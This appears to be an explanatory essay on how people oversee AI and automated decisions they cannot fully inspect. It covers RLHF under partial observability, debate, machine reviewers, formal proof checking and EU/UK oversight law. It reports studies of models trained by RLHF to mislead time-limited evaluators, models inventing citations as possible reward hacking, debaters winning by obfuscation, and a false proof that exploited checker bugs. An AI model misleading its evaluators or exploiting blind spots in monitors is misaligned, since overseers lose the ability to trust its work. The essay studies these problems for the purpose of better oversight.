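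The trusting evaluator never believes that she is looking at a quick check, so her comparisons contain no information about y, however many she makes.

Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean what feedback leaves undetermined about the return function. It consists of every change G′ to the return function that leaves all the evaluator's expected returns the same, so that Σ B(s′ | o) G′(s′) = 0 for every observation o. G′ must also be a return function that rewards for individual states could produce. If the only such change is zero, feedback determines the return up to a constant, as under full observability. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Otherwise, a return function can fit all the feedback and still lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

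They tried the method on four small simulated cases of a system installing software. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. The evaluator was also simulated, so they knew her beliefs exactly.

Nobody can write down the probability a real person assigns to every possible history of a complex system. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They also show that developers can use a broader model than the true one if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but have not tested this. Li and colleagues object that manually specified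 belief models do not transfer to open-ended tasks.

### Is an unread item the same as a hidden one?

The theorem concerns observations that the evaluator does not receive, but in practice she may have the whole file and not open it. Li and colleagues treat the two cases alike, reasoning that evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess a full record judge from part of it. This is correct if her reading follows a fixed rule. If she always reads only the summary, O(s) is the summary, and the theorem applies just as it would if she could not open the file. It also applies if she opens the file whenever the summary shows a problem, because what she sees still depends only on what the system did.

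A file the evaluator might open at random differs from one she cannot open. Suppose the trusting evaluator scores each check, reads a random share a of the files in full, and judges those correctly. Quick checks then look worth 10 − 8a on average, while thorough checks with short summaries still look worth 8. If training uses her average scores, quick checks lose their advantage once she reads more than 25% of the files. As with the supplier who might skip a test, a penalty for each discovery would reduce the share she needs to read. The theorem assumes that the same record always produces the same observation, so it does not cover random reading.

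The evaluator may also read everything and still misjudge it, as Lang and Forré point out. The 2024 model can represent a consistent misjudgement as a mistaken belief, so the theorem still holds. It cannot represent an evaluator who would reject a file in the morning but accept it later when tired, because it assigns her one fixed belief for each observation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets often include timestamps, which might help researchers look for such changes.

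So far, the evaluator has guessed what the unread part contains, but she might instead ignore it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) models robot training by giving each feature of the robot's behaviour a weight for how much it influences a person's choice in a given comparison. If the weight is zero, she chooses as if the feature did not exist, just as she would if it were hidden from her. But the robot can later ask a question that draws her attention to the feature.

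Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, allows for attention between these extremes. The log odds that a person prefers one item to another are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference she would find after full consideration, β is now her attention to that comparison, and η is any bias unrelated to quality. If people split almost evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 gives the same odds as a difference of 2 with attention of 0.1. When differences are small and attention falls to a tenth, a researcher needs about 100 times as many comparisons to learn which answer is better.

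Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the fault in C is easiest to see beside B. If each pair appears equally often, the standard method of fitting one score to each item ranks B above A because it treats the obvious difference between B and C as a large one.

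Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena. No single set of scores could account for the votes (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small and could also arise from combining different people's votes on different questions.

### Measurements with evaluators who have little time

Evaluators often work quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items from each of two datasets, taking just under a minute per item on average. Explaining their reasoning afterwards took between four and a half and just over five minutes more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked evaluators of AI-written legal work to try to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, and told them they could skim documents of over 100 pages. They had access to these documents but not enough time to examine them fully, since reading even 100 pages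 in 20 minutes would leave 12 seconds a page.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects the judgments of people with limited time. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved more of the system's work, although it was correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the answers both before and after RLHF.

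Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious faults in the training. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, and in about 86–88% of cases the system received too little of it to work out the correct answer. When they corrected both faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

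The criticism seems right about the cause. A reward model without the passage resembles the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model, who cannot see what matters, but the system in their model has full information. Here the system often lacked the information to answer correctly, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. Still, people given three minutes accepted many more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive, whatever had made them persuasive.

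Letting evaluators see more of the consequences can help. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised customers who were simulated by another AI model and could not see all the products' features. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. When they saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both rose. The second method also did better in a study with human participants.

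In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Shin told AI systems to open files one at a time and used logs of their actions to check whether they had. Nine people who read only the systems' written replies identified none of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied. The replies may not have fooled them, since someone who suspected every system would get the same result. Extra time would not have helped these evaluators, because the answer was in the logs, which they did not have.

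Citations are a purer case of something people could check but often do not. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available language models before and after the later stages of training, which included training on preferences. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the later versions but not in the original ones overall. A scoring program that used only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

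This fits the idea that evaluators rewarded citations without looking them up. But the models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to give sources they did not know. Naboulsi had also predicted that invented citations would increase most where inventing them was most tempting, but they did not. To show that rewarding unchecked citations causes models to invent them, a researcher would have to change the rewards during training.

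## What can take the place of human inspection?

People who cannot read every file or look up every citation can instead rely on a system's track record, ask for a proof, wait for complaints or have other machines check it. These methods greatly reduce how much a person has to examine, but none of them eliminates the need for human inspection.

### Track record

Durán and Formanek base computational reliabilism on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but the same is not true of a bad machine that made one good cup by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, the process is a computer simulation. Scientists are justified in believing its results if it gives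 trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can inspect its steps.

Evidence of reliability then has to come from outside the computation. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build different models of the same thing and see which results they share. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5–10% more of the population affected.
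- A history of successes and failures: researchers know which techniques have worked before and which have not.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger. Unlike Goldman, they require a researcher who relies on a method of verification to be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

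An insurer could validate its software by having doctors decide a few hundred past claims without seeing the software's answers, then comparing their decisions with the software's. Someone would still have to examine those claims and how the insurer chose them. Validation is harder here than in weather forecasting, where the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right. A wrongful denial looks like a correct one until somebody reads the file, so a long history of denials with few appeals doesn't show that the denials were correct.

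Past reliability may also not extend to new cases. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in another, and the same can happen within a single system. Suppose software correctly decides 99.5% of 950 claims for common conditions but only 60% of 50 claims for rare ones. It is right 97.5% of the time overall, but a patient with a rare disease can infer very little about her own claim from that figure. The same decision can be described as "deciding claims" or as "deciding claims for rare diseases", and reliabilists need to say which description to use when judging reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The insurer could test each group separately, but that takes more inspection. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 1% in each of 20 groups would take about 6,000 error-free cases, instead of 300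 for the system as a whole.

Years of trouble-free use have a similar limit. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, discuss "soak testing", which means running a program for a long time and recording its errors. They see much merit in it, but like other testing, it reaches few of the possible paths through most programs.

A track record also gives the insurer a reason to believe that a denial is correct without giving the patient a reason she can contest. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, but it seems unfair to hold them liable on that evidence alone. The comparison is imperfect, because software usually considers some facts about the individual claim. A patient might also sensibly prefer an unexplained system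 that is wrong once in 1,000 cases to a doctor who explains everything and is wrong once in 20, but the insurer normally makes that choice for her.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a track record by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to examine the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

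Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the most extreme example so far. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete Lean version, which its staff had produced in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. The code has about 43.1 million lines, which would take nearly 500 days to read at one line per second without stopping. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the work also uncovered a fault in a published argument for one of the component theorems, which the team then proved another way.

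Some new results can realistically be checked only by machine. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a printed proof would be too long for any human to check, so Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. An OpenAI model proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The company asked five physicists to assess the result. They checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, but did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page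 proof in ordinary language. The same check would matter for a benefits system, because a proof that the system never refuses an eligible claimant would be worthless if the code defined "eligible" as "approved by the system".

A valid formal proof also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the theorem was formally proved even though the supplied argument was wrong.

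Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one step, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They say that the Lean code cannot show that the paper is right, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. The theorem itself stands, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper would still have to check that step herself.

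The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel. In an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it.

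Several independently written checkers exist, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This protects well against accidents but less well against someone trying to get a false proof accepted. The release notes from Lean (2026) report that an external checker called nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

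Engineers use similar methods on ordinary software. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions researchers in France who used them to catch bugs in a program that calculates family benefits. Such a check compares the program with a specification, a statement of what it should do. Symons and Horner point out that a program can satisfy its specification and still do other things. If the specification only says to cut a piece of wood, dynamite satisfies it as well as a saw. They also argue that no method can verify all software, but people can still verify particular programs.

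### Showing that an agency followed a secret rule

An agency may need to keep some rules secret, such as the DWP's criteria for reviewing Universal Credit claims, so that dishonest claimants cannot adapt to them. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues explain how an agency could show that it applied one rule to everyone without revealing the rule. The method relies on a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a document in a sealed envelope and leaving it on a table in public view. It works roughly as follows:

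1. Before deciding any claims, the agency writes its rule, picks a long random number r, and publishes c = H(rule, r). H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters.
2. When a claim arrives, the agency publishes a similar commitment to the claimant's data.
3. It announces its decision with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces this decision.
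4. Anyone can run a program that checks the proof. A court can later order the agency to reveal the rule and r, and confirm that they produce c.

The agency cannot secretly change the rule after seeing who has applied, because finding another rule that produces the same c is practically impossible. The random number keeps outsiders from working out the rule. Without it, if the rule were just a cut-off between 1 and 1,000, they could compute c for all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched.

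Kroll and colleagues also apply commitments to lotteries, such as the one the United States uses to award some immigrant visas. The agency commits to a secret number in advance, and officials later combine it with a number they generate in public, for instance by rolling dice. Neither number alone determines the winners, so the agency cannot choose them.

These methods establish a property called procedural regularity, which even a terrible rule can have. If an agency committed to refusing everyone from a certain district, and did so, every proof would pass. The proofs would also pass if a clerk had mistyped a claimant's wages, because they show only that the decision follows from the data the agency committed to. The claimant therefore has to check her own data, and someone with legal authority has to judge the rule.

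An agency could prove that a secret rule has a certain property, such as ignoring a claimant's sex. But a person still has to decide which properties matter. A rule that ignores sex might use working hours or job titles that differ greatly between men and women.

### Complaints

An official can also wait for the people a system affects to report its mistakes. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress supervises agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek remedies.

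Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it sensibly preferred "fire alarms", a system in which others bring problems to its attention. Legislators who look for problems themselves spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody. When they rely on complaints, they hear about the problems voters care about and can take credit for solving them, while the people who complain bear much of the cost.

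Complaints are a good way to detect a repeated fault but a much worse way to get every case corrected. If a fault affected 60 patients, and each independently had a 5% chance of appealing (the rate Cigna expected), there would be a 95% chance of at least one appeal. But if 3,000 patients received wrongful denials, about 150 would appeal at that rate, and an insurer that corrected only their claims would leave the other 2,850 denials in place. If it treated each successful appeal as a reason to search for similar claims, it could correct many of the others, although someone would have to recognise what the claims had in common.

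People can complain about a decision only if they know about it, suspect it was wrong, and have somewhere to take the complaint. Some people never learn that a decision was made, such as those to whom software did not show a job advertisement. iTutorGroup's older applicants knew they had been rejected, but not why. If a billing system overcharged 100,000 customers by $2 each, it would take $200,000 in total, but most of the customers would not find $2 worth an hour on the phone.

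Other errors benefit the person who would have to report them. The US government measures mistakes in its Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, by adding the overpayments to the underpayments. A household that receives too much may not realise it, and has little reason to complain if it does. State auditors therefore examine a random sample of cases each month instead of relying on complaints. They re-interview participants and collect new information about their circumstances.

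A lack of complaints is therefore hard to interpret. If an agency receives none from a district, it may be treating people there well, or they may not know how to complain. The agency can find out which by inspecting a random sample of decisions from the districts with the fewest complaints. Patrols like this work well alongside fire alarms, because complaints direct inspectors to known problems while patrols look for problems that nobody reports.

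### Machine reviewers

Software can also do the reviewing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

In the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. One paper, for example, lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader would ask whether they had left out results that did not suit them. Litvak had started with simpler errors, but the models found them so easily that they were useless as a test.

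Omissions also limit what machines can find in benefit cases. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated an AI tool that checks case files and flags possible errors for a person to review. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool could detect a mistyped wage, because the pay stub is in the file, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because that income leaves no trace.

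Under the simulation's main assumptions, reviewing the cases that a statistical model rated as risky cost about seven times as much as combining those ratings with AI flags. Much of this advantage arises because the reviewer knows where to look. If 80% of flags point to a real error, each flag takes five minutes to review, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors she is shown, she corrects one error about every eight minutes. Without flags, she spends ten minutes on each part of a file and has a 50% chance of correcting any error there. If one part in ten contained an error, each correction would take 200 minutes. Even if only 20% of flags pointed to real errors, each correction would take about 31 minutes. The advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but nobody has yet shown how well such a tool performs on real SNAP cases.

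Machine reviewers can also produce more comments than people can read. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it caught. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 43 hours. The 11 systems Litvak ranked made 3,641 comments in total. Many were probably duplicates, but someone would have to sort them. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms. Some that matched no planted error may have been right, because the original papers had problems of their own.

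### Who checks the checker?

An agency can measure a machine reviewer's misses by planting errors, as it would with a human inspector. To measure false alarms, someone has to judge what the machine flags. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, did both with a checker that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. The researchers also examined 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

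They then ran the checker on 2,500 papers, and it flagged more than 11,000 mistakes, an average of 4.7 per paper. People had examined only a small fraction of these. If the two rates held for all the papers, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper, because the checker missed more mistakes than it flagged wrongly. But the rates may not hold, because the researchers chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

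Test results for one machine reviewer may not hold for another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems. Given the same instructions, three leading AI models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. The best system in each field caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the issues they raised on copies without planted errors were false alarms.

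Access to outside evidence helped a machine reviewer catch many more of the citation errors planted in the astrophysics papers. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited works caught 47% of them, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead on the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have already learned more of the literature. An agency could similarly let a machine reviewer check employers' payroll records, for instance, as well as the documents an applicant supplied.

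AI models also did most of the marking in these studies. Litvak used one to identify comments that matched a planted error, and spot-checked its decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies and compared its marking with a human's on one paper. Checking machines with other machines leads to the regress that Durán and Formanek could not end, in which each checker needs a checker of its own. In practice, the regress ends when a person examines a sample of the last machine's judgements and decides that the machine is good enough.

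### When a second opinion repeats the first

Adding another machine reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of the errors. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

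m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of problems, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 19.5% of problems would get past both of them, more than twice the 9% that would if their misses were independent.

Litvak's results show that using different reviewers helps, but only to a point. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the number caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the 11 ranked systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been about 0.015%, and together they would probably have caught all 100. They missed seven because some errors were hard for every system.

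A machine reviewer may miss many of a system's errors if it resembles that system. Suppose 10% of a system's decisions are wrong and the reviewer never raises false alarms. If the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong decisions, only 3.2% of the decisions it passes are wrong. If it was built from the same model and shares most of the system's blind spots, it might catch only 10% of them, and 9.1% of the decisions it passes would be wrong. Its review would then barely reduce the error rate, even though it might have caught 70% of errors in a general test. An agency should therefore test a machine reviewer on the mistakes that the agency's own system makes.

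### Debate before a judge who sees little

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different use for a second machine in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows much less than they do decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so that the judge only has to examine the points the debaters disagree on.

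"AI Safety via Debate" tested whether a debate could help a judge who sees only part of a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Part of the gain may have come from the debate leaving the judge only two digits to choose between.

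The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not invent any. In a debate about a benefit claim, the judge would similarly need to know that a quoted medical letter was genuine and complete. Debate reduces the number of items she has to examine, but she must still have access to them and be able to judge them.

Chess illustrates the theoretical case for debate. Suppose one expert claims that White can force a win within 40 moves, and there are about 30 possible moves at each turn. A judge would have to examine about 10^59 lines of play to check them all. But if a second expert plays Black and tries to refute the claim, the judge only has to watch one game. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge can settle a much larger class of questions this way than with help from a single adviser. However, if Black plays badly, the judge will see White win and may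 believe a false claim.

Early experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading a short argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments with longer debates went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

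Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The models could quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because training a single system to please its evaluators can make those evaluators less accurate.

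These experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, a situation where debate should help most. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate did better than a single adviser on every task. It also did better than the judge answering alone when only the debaters had a text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

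A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose the argument has 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. If it can challenge only one step and has to guess, it has a 1% chance of choosing the right one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by having one system break a claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true, so the second system does not have to name the faulty one. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the answer does not depend on very small differences in those estimates.

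Debate is unlikely to save time on an insurance claim that a doctor could read in five minutes. It is more promising for material that nobody could read in full, such as a month of an AI agent's logs. But debate reveals a fault only if one of the debaters notices it. If both debaters come from the same model, and neither notices that a medical letter is missing from a file, the judge will not learn that it is missing, however long they argue.

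## What do oversight laws expect of a human reviewer?

Several laws require a person to oversee an automated system or review its decisions, even if other machines could check it well. Some are fairly specific about the reviewer's authority and competence, but they do not specify how much time the reviewer needs. None of the laws expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch faults.

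### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit scoring and public services. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, but it does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most of them in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late.

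The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a scoring tool in mid-2027 may therefore have three years before the tool must comply.

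The first paragraph of the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Minimising risk does not mean catching every fault, so the article does not assume full observability. The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

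The fourth paragraph lists what reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. This takes skill and sustained attention, and the anomalies have to be visible in what she monitors.
- (b) Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The text names this tendency as automation bias.
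- (c) Interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This takes authority, and enough time to form a view of her own.
- (e) Stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

These abilities cover much of Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight. Points (d) and (e) give the reviewer causal power, and (a) and (c) give her epistemic access. The list does not require her to want to reduce the risk.

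The fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they find the same faces hard to tell apart. The rule also doubles the number of checks, so an office with the same staff would have half as much time for each one. Lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

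The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the text does not mention time, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Suppose an office gives a competent, well-trained official full authority to overrule its software but assigns her 400 files a day. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Whether the office has broken the law depends on how a regulator or court reads "support".

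Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record when each official opened and approved a file, they could show which reviews were hasty. But six months may be too short. An outside reviewer read Nick van Terheyden's medical record seven months after his vitamin D test. By then, a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted its logs of the case.

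### A duty to be aware of bias

Article 14 of the AI Act is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) could establish in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much people rely on a machine. A provider could print a warning on every screen and have no say over whether a reviewer gets 400 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes, because Article 26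 requires competence and support, and courts should read it together with the article on the provider's duty. They call this reading plausible but not certain.

Awareness may not be enough. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as simply notifying reviewers. They argue that this would not satisfy Article 14, because it requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether it is without checking that the measures work.

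A warning that does change behaviour could make reviewers reject too many correct outputs. In signal detection terms, it might change a reviewer's criterion (how readily she rejects outputs) without improving her sensitivity (how well she tells correct outputs from incorrect ones). Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines take over decisions.

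### When does a reviewer count?

Data protection law restricts decisions that no person really makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

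LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the British public sector, explains that a human reviewer has two roles. Her involvement can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and reviewing decisions can be a legal duty in its own right. Because of the first role, an organisation could try to escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 rule this out by requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

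The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

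The Court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that, under a narrower reading, neither the agency nor the lender would explain the score. The agency would not have to, because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

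Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person who signs it has full power to decide otherwise. On their reading, a deployer could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still break Article 22. The judgment is narrower because it concerns an agency that supplies a score to a separate lender. If an office runs its own software and employs its own reviewers, the gap that troubled the Court does not arise in the same way, and a court might want to know more about what the reviewers do.

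A reviewer's rate of agreement with the machine would not, by itself, show how well she catches its errors. Suppose she overrules 100 of 10,000 recommendations, so she agrees with 99% of them. If those 100 were the only wrong recommendations, she caught every error. But if they were among 1,000 wrong ones, she missed 900.

Britain still distinguishes real from nominal review but has changed the consequences of that distinction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but the Act does not define "meaningful". In the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), anyone assessing a person's reconsideration of a decision must consider how far the new conclusion depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. A minister can also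 specify by regulation when involvement counts as meaningful. LOTI's report recommends that human review be timely, meaningful and competent, which comes closer than the Act to mentioning time.

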